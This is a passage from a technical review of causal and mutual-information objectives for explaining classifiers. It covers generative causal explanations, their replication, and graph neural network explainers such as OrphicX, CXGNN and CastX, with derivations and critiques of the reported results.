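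The generator draws α and β independently from standard normal distributions, so training can estimate C by sampling. In the main experiments, each training step draws 100 values of α and, for each of them, 25 values of β. The decoder produces the resulting 2,500 images and the classifier processes them all. Averaging the 25 outputs that share the value α_i gives p̂(y|α_i), and averaging all 2,500 gives p̂(y). The estimate is then

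Ĉ = −Σ_y p̂(y) log p̂(y) + (1/100) Σ_i Σ_y p̂(y|α_i) log p̂(y|α_i),

which is the entropy of the output minus the average entropy that remains once α is set. Using only 25 values of β makes the estimate slightly too high. For a two-class classifier that is always certain of its answer, factors with no influence at all would score about 0.03 bits. The gradient of this estimate passes back through the classifier to the generator, so the method works only for classifiers that supply gradients. The classifier's own parameters stay fixed.

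To choose K, L and λ, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues recommend starting with D alone and no causal factors, and raising L until D stops improving. This gives the total number of factors needed to represent the data. They then convert β factors into α factors one at a time, raising λ after each conversion until D is close to its original value again. Once a further conversion no longer increases C, they go back to the settings from just before C levelled off. For a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s, this procedure gave one causal factor, seven others and λ = 0.05. A flexible generator can often make one factor follow the predicted probability of an 8, however many features that probability depends on, so the single causal factor doesn't mean that the classifier uses a single feature.

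### A case with an exact solution

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues solve the problem exactly for a simple classifier. The data X have a standard normal distribution in N dimensions, and the generator is linear:

g(α,β) = w_α α + W_β β + ε,

with one factor α, N−1 factors β and noise ε of variance γ in each dimension. The classifier is P(Y=1|x) = Φ(aᵀx), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The vector a is the classifier's normal vector, which stands at right angles to the boundary between the classes. Moving an input along a changes the prediction, and moving it parallel to the boundary changes nothing. If w_α and the columns of W_β all have length √(1−γ), the best w_α is parallel to a, and every column of W_β is perpendicular to it.

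The proof starts from the symmetry of the generated data around zero. Both classes have probability ½ whichever way the factors point, so H(Y) is always 1 bit, and maximising C means minimising the entropy that remains once α is known. Averaging over β and the noise gives

P(Y=1|α) = Φ( α·aᵀw_α / √(1 + aᵀW_βW_βᵀa + γ‖a‖²) ).

The entropy falls as this probability moves away from ½ in either direction. The numerator is largest when w_α is parallel to a. The denominator is smallest when the β directions are perpendicular to a, because β then adds no variation to the prediction. For example, if a has length 3, the noise is negligible and the factor directions are perpendicular to each other, then a unit change in α moves the expression inside Φ by 3 when w_α is parallel to a. The change is 0.9 at an angle of 45 degrees and zero at a right angle. Perpendicular factor directions also reproduce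 the data distribution exactly, so C and D agree here, and the result holds for every λ above zero.

C and D conflict for a classifier that returns 1 only when two conditions with perpendicular normal vectors both hold. With two causal factors and no β, C pulls both factors towards the diagonal between the normal vectors, since the prediction changes most in that direction. Two factors that point the same way cannot cover two-dimensional data, so D pushes them apart. The factors nearly coincide when λ is small and become closer to perpendicular as λ grows. The explanation therefore depends on λ, which is a setting of the explainer rather than a property of the classifier.

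### Is the causal term mutual information under another name?

Proposition 2 of the paper states that I(α→Y) = I(α;Y), which follows from the general proof in the previous section because nothing in the graph causes α. The sampling procedure therefore estimates both quantities, and an objective written with I(α;Y), without any reference to interventions, would train exactly the same generator.

The NeurIPS reviewers of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' paper focused on this point. The first of the four considered the causal framing unnecessary, because α and β are roots of the graph and the do-operation is therefore trivial. The third wrote that the causal arguments immediately reduce to arguments about information, and regarded Proposition 2 as more of an observation than a result. The fourth found the connection insightful but suggested calling the factors "informative" instead of "causal"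 and presenting the derivation as a new interpretation of a familiar objective, since earlier methods already had good reasons to maximise mutual information. After O'Shaughnessy and colleagues promised to revise the paper's storyline, the first and fourth reviewers each raised their score by a point.

In a randomised trial, the association between treatment and outcome measures the treatment's effect, because only chance decides who gets the treatment. The factors α are also set by chance, through a random number generator, so the second reviewer went too far in arguing that a measure of statistical association can never measure causality. The published paper makes its causal interpretation conditional on these modelling decisions. It also notes that the same reasoning gives a causal interpretation to InfoGAN, an earlier image generator whose training rewards mutual information between some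 latent factors and the generated image. The interpretation applies in the same way to any generator with independent factors. The other three reviewers were right that the causal derivation justifies a way of interpreting the score but doesn't change the training.

### What the generator and the independence assumption contribute

The important difference from L2X is that a generator gives the classifier complete images. The classifier's own output is used to compute the score, so training doesn't need a second predictor that an explainer could pass a hidden code to.

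D keeps these images realistic only to the extent that the generator can represent the data. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested small generators on a classifier of clothing images. With 8 filters per layer instead of 64, changing an α factor still altered the prediction and changing a β factor still didn't, but the generated images looked little like the training images. α and β can therefore be cleanly separated even when the explanation describes inputs that the classifier would rarely receive.

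A less obvious drawback of independent factors is that one factor can change both a feature the classifier uses and one it ignores. The paper illustrates its method with a classifier that detects an object's colour and ignores its shape. Suppose that red and blue objects are equally common, and that 90% of the red ones are circles and 90% of the blue ones are squares. Shape then has 0.53 bits of mutual information with the output despite having no effect on it. A generator that fits these data with independent factors can let α set the colour, which gives the maximum flow of 1 bit. But it must also make 90% of red objects circles and only 10% of blue ones. Since β has the same distribution for both colours, at least 80% of its values must give a circle with red and a square with blue. A user who changes α from red to blue while β stays fixed will therefore usually see a circle turn into a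 square.

The flow of 1 bit is correct, since α does control the prediction. Independent factors remove the confounding between α and β by moving the correlation into the generator, where one factor changes both colour and shape. This makes "α causes the prediction" true by construction, but the user still can't tell from the picture whether the colour or the shape was responsible.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) address the same kind of confounding by starting from a concept that people can name, which specifies what an intervention should change. They define the concept's causal effect as how its presence or absence changes a network's predictions, and they use a VAE to approximate the intervention when they can't easily perform it directly. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues point out that this approach requires labelled examples of the concept, which their own method doesn't need.

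Independence also does not identify the individual factors within α. A multidimensional standard normal distribution is unchanged by rotation, so the generator can rotate the α factors among themselves without changing the distribution of images or I(α;Y). Two factors that separately control the sleeves and the width of a garment therefore score the same under this objective as two that each change a mixture of both. The classifier's output helps determine which factors belong in α and which in β, but how α is divided into single factors depends on other details of the training.

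### Digits and clothes

The first image experiment explained a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy. Changing the one causal factor turned 3s into 8s and back, while thickness and slant stayed roughly the same. Changing the seven β factors altered these style features but not the prediction. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared these pictures with heat maps from LIME, L2X and two other methods. A heat map can mark the pixels where a loop closes, but it cannot separate the loop from the thickness of the stroke at the same place. Two reviewers questioned this comparison because the explanations take different forms. One would have preferred a comparison with generative models that separate latent factors without using the classifier, which would have shown how much C adds to an ordinary generator.

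The quantitative tests used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothes, and a classifier that recognises t-shirts, dresses and coats with 95.2% accuracy. The explainer had two causal factors (α) and four others (β). Each α factor had a large information flow to the output, and each β factor had a small one. This mainly confirms that training succeeded, since training had directly raised the flow from α.

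A second test is more independent because it starts from real images. The encoder converts a validation image into factors, a random draw replaces one of them, and the classifier labels the decoded result. Randomising either α factor substantially reduced the classifier's accuracy, but randomising a β factor made almost no difference. The paper reports both tests in bar charts, without numerical values for individual factors.

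One reviewer noticed that the two tests rank the causal factors differently. The second factor had the higher flow, but randomising the first reduced accuracy more. This may be because the flow from one factor averages over all the others, while the accuracy test keeps the others at their values for a particular image. The accuracy test would then capture effects that a factor has in combination with others, which plain flow can miss completely, as in the exclusive-or.

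The paper reports a joint flow of 1.03 nats, or about 1.49 bits, for the two causal factors, out of a possible 1.58 bits for three classes. Knowing α therefore leaves at most 0.10 bits of uncertainty about the output. The error probability of the best guess from α is at most half the remaining entropy in bits, so the guess is wrong no more than 5% of the time. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues treat this as a certificate that their generator is large enough, and conclude that the causal factors explain at least 95% of the classifier's behaviour. However, the calculation averages over generated images, so the certificate applies to real images only to the extent that the generator reproduces them.

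The first reviewer objected that the proof about β assumes normally distributed data, but the same number can be used to limit β's contribution without that assumption. By the chain rule, I(α;Y) + I(β;Y|α) cannot exceed H(Y), so if α leaves at most 0.10 bits of H(Y) unaccounted for, β can contribute no more than that. This limit depends on using plain flow. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also analyse the version with β imposed, which in their graph equals I(α;Y) + I(α;β|Y). The extra term is larger when the effects of α depend on β, so a generator trained on that version could leave β with considerable influence.

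### The replication

Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, rebuilt the method largely from the paper's description because the published code did not run at first. They reproduced the results for 3s and 8s, for a second digit classifier that distinguishes 1, 4 and 9, and for the clothes. They also extended the measurements of flow and accuracy to the digits, and again found that α mattered while β had hardly any effect.

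The procedure for choosing K, L and λ was harder to reproduce, since the paper doesn't define when a score "plateaus" or "approaches" its earlier value. Verhoeven and colleagues used their own definitions and arrived at one causal factor, nine other factors and λ = 0.001 for the 3s and 8s. Their λ was a fiftieth of the original, but the resulting explanations did not differ significantly. The method seems to tolerate a wide range of settings, at least on this simple task.

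Estimating C made training take 4.7 to 6.4 times as long. On the same hardware, an ordinary VAE took four to five and a half minutes to train on each image task, while the version with the causal term took 24 to 34 minutes. The extra time comes from sending 1,875 to 2,500 additional images, depending on the task, through the decoder and classifier at every step. The networks were small, and the images were 28 by 28 pixels.

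Verhoeven and colleagues then tried to explain a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 84% accuracy. Training the text generator alone, with 32 latent factors, took more than five hours. Including the causal term from the start would have made training impractically slow, so they trained the generator first and added the term afterwards. The causal score stopped improving within three epochs in every run, and the factors never separated into those that affected the classifier and those that didn't.

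The failure is weak evidence against the objective itself. VAEs for text often suffer from posterior collapse, in which the decoder learns to ignore the latent factors, which then cannot influence a classifier. Verhoeven and colleagues had to use a special training schedule to prevent this, and they accept that problems with text generation may explain the result. Their experiment does show how much the method depends on a good generator. L2X does not need a generator, and it handled whole film reviews in 2018.

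### Binary concepts

Tran and colleagues tried to make the factors easier to interpret by giving the generator more structure. Each concept has a switch γ, which is 0 or 1, and a continuous factor for the concept's variants, such as the length of a stroke. The generator receives the product of the two, which is zero only when the concept is off, because the continuous factor is always at least 0.5. Further factors describe global style, such as slant. Training rewards the information flow from the switches to the output, which again equals the mutual information I(γ;Y).

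For a classifier of the letters A to F, the method found switches for a bottom, a middle and a right-hand stroke. Removing the bottom stroke from an E turned it into an F, removing the middle stroke turned it into a C, and adding a right-hand stroke turned it into a B. Tran and colleagues also applied the earlier method to this classifier, with ten continuous factors, three of them causal. The most influential factor affected all three strokes. Decreasing it turned one D into a B and another D into a C, so it had a strong effect on the classifier but no single meaning. One would expect this from an objective that scores the causal factors jointly and does not change when they are mixed.

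In an experiment with the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, one switch replaced any 4, 7 or 9 with a complete 1. This changed the prediction as much as any switch could, but it didn't show what distinguishes a 1 from the other digits. Tran and colleagues therefore added two penalties, one on the number of pixels a switch changes and another on switches that both add and remove pixels. With both penalties, the method found a switch for the top stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1.

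The penalty on altered pixels also discourages confounded features. Tran and colleagues want to avoid concepts such as the sky in pictures of aeroplanes, which may accompany a prediction without causing it. A switch that adds an aeroplane and the sky together could have the same information flow as one that adds only the aeroplane. When the flows are equal, the penalty favours the smaller change.

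Tran and colleagues tested the causal term by training on the same four digits ten times with it and ten times without it, keeping the penalties in both cases. They scored the results by the total transition effect. For each switch and each class, this score adds the fraction of images that change class when the switch is forced on to the fraction that change when it is forced off. These values are summed over the classes and averaged over the switches. With four classes, the score runs from 0, when no switch changes a prediction, to 4, when every flip changes one. (The printed formula also counts images that stay in their class, which would give every model a score of 8.) Without the causal term, training failed to find switches that affected the classifier. Tran and colleagues plot the individual runs but report no averages, so the size of the difference isn't clear from the text.

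The result is plausible, because a generator trained without the term receives no information about the classifier, so nothing in training ties its latent factors to the classifier's decisions. The result supports using the classifier's output during training, but it doesn't show that information flow is a better objective than mutual information, since removing I(γ;Y) removes both.

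## Does adjusting for node attributes improve explanations of graph neural networks?

When a generator draws its latent factors at random, information flow equals mutual information, so deriving the objective causally doesn't change the training. OrphicX, a method for explaining predictions about graphs, also maximises information flow over latent factors, but its designers argue that a confounder remains and that adjusting for it makes information flow differ from mutual information. If they are right, using the causal measure does change the training here.

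A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. The adjacency matrix A records which nodes are joined by an edge, and the matrix X holds each node's attributes, such as the type of atom. In earlier sections X stood for the whole input, but here the input is A and X together. A graph neural network, or GNN, computes a list of numbers for every node over several rounds. In each round, a node receives messages from its neighbours, combines them and updates its own numbers. After three rounds, these numbers can depend on anything up to three edges away. The GNN then predicts a class for each node, or pools the numbers and predicts a class for the whole graph. The usual explanation is an explanatory subgraph, which is a rationale made of edges.

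### The mutual-information baseline

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for the small subgraph G_S, with attributes X_S, that maximises

I(Y;(G_S,X_S)) = H(Y) − H(Y|G = G_S, X = X_S).

H(Y) doesn't depend on the subgraph, so this amounts to minimising the second term. L2X needed a second network to average over natural inputs, but GNNExplainer skips that average. A GNN accepts graphs of any size, so GNNExplainer runs it on the subgraph alone and uses the resulting class probabilities. Deleting the other edges is an intervention on the model's input, so the standard "mutual information" baseline for graphs is already interventional. An edge that merely co-occurs with important edges gets no credit unless the GNN responds to it.

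Minimising entropy has a loophole. Suppose the GNN gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 on the full graph, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A subgraph that gives 0.99 to the opposite class leaves only 0.08 bits and would count as an excellent explanation. The version that Ying and colleagues run in practice closes the loophole by fixing the predicted class ŷ and minimising

−log P(Y = ŷ | A ⊙ σ(M), X).

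M contains one learned number per edge, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the edge by that value. Further terms in the objective favour small masks with values near 0 or 1, and a threshold turns the final mask into a subgraph. A second mask can select attributes. It replaces unselected attributes with random draws from the data instead of zeros, because setting an important attribute to zero would have little effect if it were already close to zero.

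As *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) observes, this objective captures sufficiency. It doesn't test whether the prediction would stay the same without the subgraph.

GNNExplainer repeats its optimisation for every prediction. PGExplainer, introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), keeps the same objective but trains one network to predict edge masks, and it treats the selection of each edge as conditionally independent of the others. Gem, a 2021 method by three of the four researchers behind OrphicX, is based on Granger causality, which defines a cause as something that helps predict its effect. Gem perturbs parts of the input graph, records how the GNN responds, and trains an explainer on the results. Its designers later criticised it for treating edges as independent. For example, if a molecule contains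 two copies of the group that decides its class, removing one may not change the GNN's output.

### Causal and spurious factors of a graph

*OrphicX* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2022) considers the causal effect of latent factors instead of edges. It uses a variational graph autoencoder whose encoder reads A and X and gives each node 16 latent factors. The first three form Z_c, the "causal" factors, and the other 13 form Z_s, the "spurious" ones. The decoder reconstructs the edges from Z_c and Z_s together. It also uses Z_c alone to produce a mask over the input's edges, and the masked graph G_c is the explanation. The decoder doesn't generate attributes, so the GNN receives reconstructed edges and attributes from the data.

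Lin and colleagues call X a confounder because it affects both the structure of the graph and the GNN's output. They therefore apply the backdoor adjustment formula, with X as the variable to adjust for, and estimate P(y|do(Z_c)) by nested sampling:

- draw 25 values of Z_c;
- draw 5 attribute matrices X from the dataset;
- for each pair of Z_c and X, draw 100 values of Z_s;
- for each of these, draw 2 graphs from the decoder.

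This gives 25,000 graphs for the GNN to classify. The average of the 1,000 outputs that share a value of Z_c estimates P(y|do(Z_c)). The flow is then calculated the same way O'Shaughnessy and colleagues calculate it for images.

Training minimises

−I(Z_c→Y) + λ₁·L + λ₂·‖A_c‖₁/‖A‖₁ + λ₃·D(f(G_c)‖f(G)).

L is the reconstruction loss of the autoencoder, which keeps the latent factors tied to real graphs. The third term is the total weight of the masked edges relative to the original ones, so it rewards sparse explanations. The last term is the relative entropy between the GNN's outputs on the explanation and on the full graph, so it rewards fidelity. The three weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2.

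The fidelity term works much like GNNExplainer's objective, since both run the GNN on the subgraph and reward agreement with the original prediction. The information flow measures how much the prediction changes when Z_c varies in a reconstructed graph. It does not involve the subgraph, and it affects the explanation only through the factors from which the decoder builds the mask.

### Are the attributes a confounder?

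To confound Z_c and Y, the attributes X would have to influence both. In the written description of the causal graph, Z_c and Z_s determine A, and A and X determine Y. The description includes no arrow from X to Z_c, and without one there is no backdoor path. The paper's introduction suggests that attributes also affect the graph structure, but an arrow from X to A wouldn't create a backdoor path, because the route Z_c → A ← X → Y begins with an arrow out of Z_c and is blocked by the collider at A. On this graph X and Z_c are independent, so P(X|Z_c) = P(X), the adjustment formula reduces to ordinary conditioning, and the flow equals mutual information. Lin and colleagues, however, say that X makes the two unequal.

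A better argument comes from how the method runs. The encoder computes Z_c partly from X, and the GNN also takes X as input, so X influences both Z_c and the GNN's output when Z_c comes from the encoder. Suppose that the GNN uses only the atoms, that one bit of X determines its output, and that the encoded Z_c matches this bit 90% of the time. Z_c then has 0.53 bits of mutual information with the output, but changing Z_c changes only the edges, which don't affect this GNN's output, so the adjusted flow is zero. An unadjusted objective could reward the encoder for copying attributes into Z_c, and the adjustment would remove that reward.

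Whether the adjustment changes anything depends on where the sampled values of Z_c come from. The paper doesn't specify whether P(Z_c) is the standard normal prior or the distribution of encoded values across the dataset. Draws from the prior are independent of X, so there is nothing to adjust for. Encoded values do depend on X, and pairing them with attributes from other graphs removes that dependence. In either case, the adjustment means drawing X separately from Z_c. A mutual-information version would differ only if each encoded Z_c were paired with the attributes of its own graph.

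Taking Z_c from the encoder also creates a second backdoor path, which the formula leaves open because it adjusts only for X. The encoder takes the original edges as input, so they influence both Z_c and Z_s, and Z_s influences the prediction through the reconstructed graph. Drawing Z_s independently of Z_c would close this path. One passage of the paper describes a practical approximation that nearly does this, but a later passage makes Z_s depend on the sampled Z_c again.

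A drawback of separate draws is that they can combine the bonds of one molecule with the atoms of another, so that a hydrogen atom, which normally forms one bond, has four. The GNN's response to such a molecule counts towards the flow as much as its response to a realistic one. The reconstruction loss doesn't prevent this, because it compares the edges with the original graph and not with the borrowed attributes. Each estimate uses only five attribute matrices, so a few unrealistic combinations could noticeably change the estimate.

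The main theorem, Theorem 2.1, also contains a mistake, though probably only in print. The denominator of the flow should be the average of P(y|do(Z_c)) weighted by P(Z_c), but the theorem omits the weight and integrates over all values of Z_c. The integral is then infinite for at least one class when Z_c is unbounded. Even with two equally likely values, the printed formula would give 0 bits instead of 1 for a perfect influence, and −1 bit instead of 0 for no influence. The derivation in the appendix and the sampling estimate both include the weight, so the mistake may not have affected the experiments.

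### Accuracy on four datasets

Lin and colleagues tested OrphicX on two artificial graphs and two collections of molecules. BA-Shapes is a random network of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached, and Tree-Cycles is a binary tree with 80 six-node rings attached. The GNN classifies individual nodes in both. Mutag has 4,337 molecules, which the GNN classifies by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, and NCI1 has 4,110 compounds screened against cancer cells. Explanation accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the GNN predicts the same class from the explanation as from the full graph. It is a yes-or-no form of sufficiency. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest explanations tested.

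| Method | BA-Shapes, 5 edges | BA-Shapes, 9 edges | Tree-Cycles, 6 edges | Tree-Cycles, 10 edges | Mutag, 50% of edges | Mutag, 90% of edges | NCI1, 50% of edges | NCI1, 90% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrphicX | 82.4 | 100 | 85.7 | 100 | 71.4 | 83.2 | 66.9 | 85.4 |
| Gem | 64.7 | 91.2 | 74.3 | 100 | 66.4 | 81.8 | 61.8 | 83.9 |
| GNNExplainer | 67.6 | 85.3 | 20.0 | 97.1 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 64.2 | 81.8 |
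| PGExplainer | 59.5 | 64.3 | 76.2 | 97.1 | 59.3 | 74.7 | 57.7 | 71.0 |

OrphicX is best or tied for best at every explanation size. Its advantage is largest for small explanations, where choosing the right edges matters most. Some of the differences are tiny. On BA-Shapes, the scores of OrphicX, Gem and GNNExplainer are all multiples of 1/34, so the gap between 97.1% for OrphicX and 94.1% for Gem at six edges is probably a single node.

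The comparison also favours OrphicX because its fidelity term trains it on almost exactly what the test measures. Lin and colleagues also searched over the number of causal factors and the three weights and reported the best configuration, while the other methods kept the settings from their original papers.

The results on the artificial graphs are not evidence that adjusting for attributes helps. In the standard versions of BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, every node has the same attributes, so X cannot confound anything, and OrphicX's lead there must come from some other part of its design.

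When OrphicX picked 90% of the edges to keep, the GNN still changed its prediction for about 17% of the Mutag molecules. Some of these predictions may have changed because the remaining fragments don't resemble the GNN's training data, rather than because the missing bonds were important.

A second test measured how well each method ranks edges inside the planted house or ring above edges outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing would score 0.5. On Tree-Cycles, OrphicX scored 0.988, GNNExplainer 0.961, PGExplainer 0.952 and Gem 0.761. Gem, the older causal method, also came last on BA-Shapes and Mutag, behind both mutual-information methods. GNNExplainer ranked edges on Tree-Cycles nearly as well as OrphicX, but its six-edge explanations preserved only 20% of the predictions, so agreement with the planted pattern doesn't ensure that an explanation is sufficient for the GNN to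 make the same prediction.

OrphicX is also faster. Once trained, it explained a Mutag molecule in 0.01 milliseconds, compared with about 250 milliseconds for GNNExplainer, which has to run a new optimisation for each molecule.

### Noise and shifted attributes

To check that the split between causal and spurious factors had worked, Lin and colleagues added random noise to one group at a time on Mutag and measured the GNN's accuracy. Without noise, accuracy was 0.935. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.3 reduced it to 0.826 when added to the causal factors, but only to 0.926 when added to the spurious ones. The spurious factors had the smaller effect even though each node has 13 of them and only three causal ones, which is good evidence that training concentrated the influence in the causal factors, Z_c. The remaining accuracy of 0.826 could be partly due to the attributes, which reach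 the GNN without passing through either group. The test doesn't show whether adjusting for the attributes helps, because a plain mutual-information objective would also reward concentrating influence in Z_c.

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues divided each set of molecules into two clusters with different node attributes, trained OrphicX on the larger cluster and tested it on the smaller one. If the adjustment had removed the influence of X, explanations should remain accurate when X changes. With 70% of the edges, accuracy on Mutag fell from 77.2% in the ordinary test to 67.1% in the shifted one, and on NCI1 from 77.1% to 71.6%. With 90% of the edges, it fell from 83.2% to 81.5% on Mutag and rose from 85.4% to 87.3% on NCI1.

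They conclude that OrphicX is robust to the shift, but a loss of ten points on Mutag is hard to reconcile with that. They didn't test any other method under the shift, or a version of OrphicX without the adjustment, so even the good results provide little evidence about the adjustment. GNNExplainer would have been an interesting comparison because it has no training phase, so a shift between training and test molecules can't affect it. In the ordinary Mutag test it scored 66.4% at the same size, about the same as OrphicX under the shift.

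### The missing ablation

In an ablation, Lin and colleagues removed the reconstruction, sparsity and fidelity terms one at a time to find out what each contributes. They kept the causal term in all three variants. Explanation accuracy fell from 0.854 to between 0.594 and 0.829 on Mutag, and from 0.832 to between 0.633 and 0.824 on NCI1, depending on which term was removed.

They did train a version without the causal term, but reported only the information flow from each latent factor. The influence was spread over all the factors instead of being concentrated in the first three, as one would expect after removing the only term that singles out those three as the main route to the prediction. This result doesn't show whether the explanatory subgraphs became less faithful. Neither does the search over settings, which allowed a weight of zero for each of the other terms but held the causal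 term's weight at 1.

OrphicX also did not test I(Z_c;Y) in place of I(Z_c→Y). This would have been easy, since it only requires each encoded Z_c to keep its own graph's attributes. OrphicX's results therefore support the method as a whole, but they don't show whether the flow term improves its explanations or whether the adjustment improves the flow term.

### Recovering a planted subgraph exactly

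Behnam and Wang (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, argue that OrphicX and Gem are only "causality-inspired". They say such methods use causal concepts to select a subgraph but never quantify cause and effect among its nodes and edges. They add that Granger causality can show that one variable helps to predict another without showing which is the cause. This second objection is weaker for a trained GNN, because anyone can change the input, which always comes before the output.

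Behnam and Wang's own method, CXGNN, builds a causal model around each node, using small neural networks to represent the effects of the surrounding nodes and edges. It trains each model to predict the central node's label, then returns the neighbourhood of the node with the highest score. They tested it on artificial graphs made by attaching a house, grid or ring to a random network or a tree, and measured the percentage of 500 graphs for which each method returned exactly the attached pattern.

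| Method | Network + house | Network + grid | Network + ring | Tree + house | Tree + ring | Tree + grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXGNN | 100 | 44.0 | 67.6 | 99.4 | 61.2 | 46.0 |
| OrphicX | 39.0 | 43.0 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 21.0 | 33.0 |
| Gem | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

OrphicX does far better than GNNExplainer here, though much worse than its paper might suggest. Exact recovery is a harsh criterion, because a single extra node counts as a complete failure. On the trees with houses, OrphicX found 96.2% of the house nodes on average, but only 41.4% of the nodes it selected belonged to the house. A house has five nodes, so OrphicX must have selected 11 or 12 nodes on average, which is almost the whole graph, since these graphs average 12 nodes. This looks more like a badly chosen size limit than a failure to tell causes from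 associations.

CXGNN's own figures seem inconsistent. On the same trees, it reportedly matched the house exactly in 99.4% of cases, yet only 61.7% of the nodes it selected belonged to the house. An exact match contains no other nodes, so the second figure would have to be at least 99.4%.

CXGNN also uses information that the other methods lack. In the artificial graphs, a node's label is 1 if it belongs to the planted pattern and 0 otherwise. CXGNN's training loss uses these labels, so the method is trained on the answers it is later scored against. Neither of its two published algorithms runs the GNN. Both take a graph and its labels as input, so CXGNN comes closer to explaining the data than the model.

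On two sets of real molecules, Behnam and Wang report that CXGNN's explanations matched the true pattern in 67% and 75% of cases, against 3.4% and 5.5% for OrphicX and zero for all the other methods. For CXGNN, they didn't require an exact match and counted any explanation that lay inside the true pattern and covered at least 60% of it. They don't say that they judged the other methods by the same rule.

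A more basic problem is that the GNN may have learned something other than the planted pattern that determines the label. In Behnam and Wang's own example, houses usually occur on trees, and a GNN may learn to recognise the tree because that is easier. A faithful explanation would then highlight the tree and score zero for recovery. Lin and colleagues similarly note that a subgraph that seems irrelevant may accurately explain a GNN that processes its input in an unexpected way.

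Even the link between pattern and label is loose in real molecules. In Mutag, 194 of the 933 molecules that contain the expert patterns, carbon rings with certain nitrogen groups, are not mutagenic. Recovering these patterns can serve as a test of faithfulness only after interventions have shown that the GNN relies on them.

### Averaging over similar graphs

Yu, Chen and colleagues, who presented the *CastX* method in 2026, criticize Gem and OrphicX for intervening on one graph at a time and for not testing whether the measured effects are statistically significant. In their example, removing a carbon–carbon bond from a single molecule has an effect of 0.35 on their scale, which makes the bond look important. But the effect averages 0.03 across variants of the molecule, with a p-value of 0.5. The criticism applies more to OrphicX's masks than to its information flow, which already averages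 over thousands of generated graphs.

CastX creates the variants by randomly adding and removing edges while preserving general features of the graph, such as its connectivity. It then removes edges one by one, looking for those whose removal changes the prediction least on average. Finally, it tests each candidate edge by shuffling the results with and without that edge, and keeps the edge if the p-value is below 0.1. At this threshold, about one in ten edges with no effect would still pass. Shuffling also discards the pairing between each edited graph and its original, so the test can miss small but consistent effects.

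Averaging protects against coincidences in a single graph, but it also changes what is being explained. A bond that matters only in one molecule may still belong in an explanation of why the GNN classified that molecule as mutagenic.

Yu and colleagues write their objective as a difference in mutual information under interventions. After several approximations, their step-by-step search maximises the average over variants of P(ŷ|G)·log P(ŷ|G′), where G is the original graph and G′ is the pruned one. Apart from the averaging and the weight P(ŷ|G), this is the log-probability that GNNExplainer already maximised in 2019 under the name of mutual information.

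## How is causal strength maximised over the input features themselves?

The methods for images and graphs in the last two sections apply information flow to latent factors, so each of them needs a generator. *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation* (Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian, 2021) applies causal strength directly to the input features. Its explainer selects k parts of each image, as L2X does, but looks for the parts with the greatest causal strength instead of the greatest mutual information. These two quantities differ even when the parts are independent, so here the causal derivation does change what the explainer learns.

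### The objective

Panda and colleagues divide an image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels and treat the classifier as a causal graph with an arrow from every patch to the output. The causal strength of a set S of patches compares the original output with the output after someone cuts the arrows from S. They assume that pixels depend only on other pixels in the same patch. The patches are then independent, and causal strength becomes conditional mutual information:

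C(X_S→Y) = I(X_S;Y|X_rest) = H(Y|X_rest) − H(Y|X),

where X_rest stands for the patches outside S. H(Y|X) doesn't depend on S, so the explainer only has to maximise H(Y|X_rest), the uncertainty about the output for someone who sees the remaining patches.

The explainer is a neural network that reads the whole image and scores every patch. It samples the patches to keep with the Gumbel-softmax trick, sets the other k to zero and passes the result to the classifier. If f(y|·) is the probability that the classifier gives to class y, training minimises

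E[ Σ_y f(y|X) log f(y|X_rest,0) ].

For a confident classifier, this is the log-probability of its original prediction after the k patches are removed. The explainer therefore learns to remove patches so that the prediction fails on the rest of the input, and the removed patches are the explanation. The method needs gradients through the classifier but no second predictor.

### Information left behind

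The chain rule splits the information in the whole input in two ways:

I(X;Y) = I(X_rest;Y) + I(X_S;Y|X_rest)
I(X;Y) = I(X_S;Y) + I(X_rest;Y|X_S).

I(X;Y) is the sum of I(X_S;Y|X_rest) and I(X_rest;Y), and it depends only on the classifier and the data. Maximising I(X_S;Y|X_rest) therefore minimises I(X_rest;Y), the information left in the unselected part. L2X instead maximises I(X_S;Y), the information in the selected part. Its objective corresponds to sufficiency, and Panda and colleagues' to comprehensiveness. Their loss is also close to the comprehensiveness score, which falls as the predicted class becomes more probable on the unselected part, and the loss uses the logarithm of that probability.

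Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, had already combined the two aims. They maximise I(X_S;Y) − I(X_rest;Y), and substituting the first chain rule gives

I(X_S;Y) − I(X_rest;Y) = I(X_S;Y) + I(X_S;Y|X_rest) − I(X;Y).

The last term is constant, so this is the L2X objective plus the one Panda and colleagues derived from causal strength. Liang and colleagues reached it by reasoning that unselected features should contain little useful information, and they made no causal argument.

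When the input contains duplicate features, penalising the information left behind can favour selecting duplicates over complementary features. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020) describes an input with two complementary features, a and b, and a duplicate of each. Suppose that a has four equally likely values, b has two, and the output reports both, for 3 bits in total. If an explainer may select two features, L2X selects a and b, which give 3 bits, over a and its duplicate, which give only 2. But removing a and b loses nothing, because their duplicates remain, while removing both copies of a loses 2 bits. The conditional objective therefore favours the two copies of a. The combined objective does too, scoring them 1 bit and scoring a and b 0 bits.

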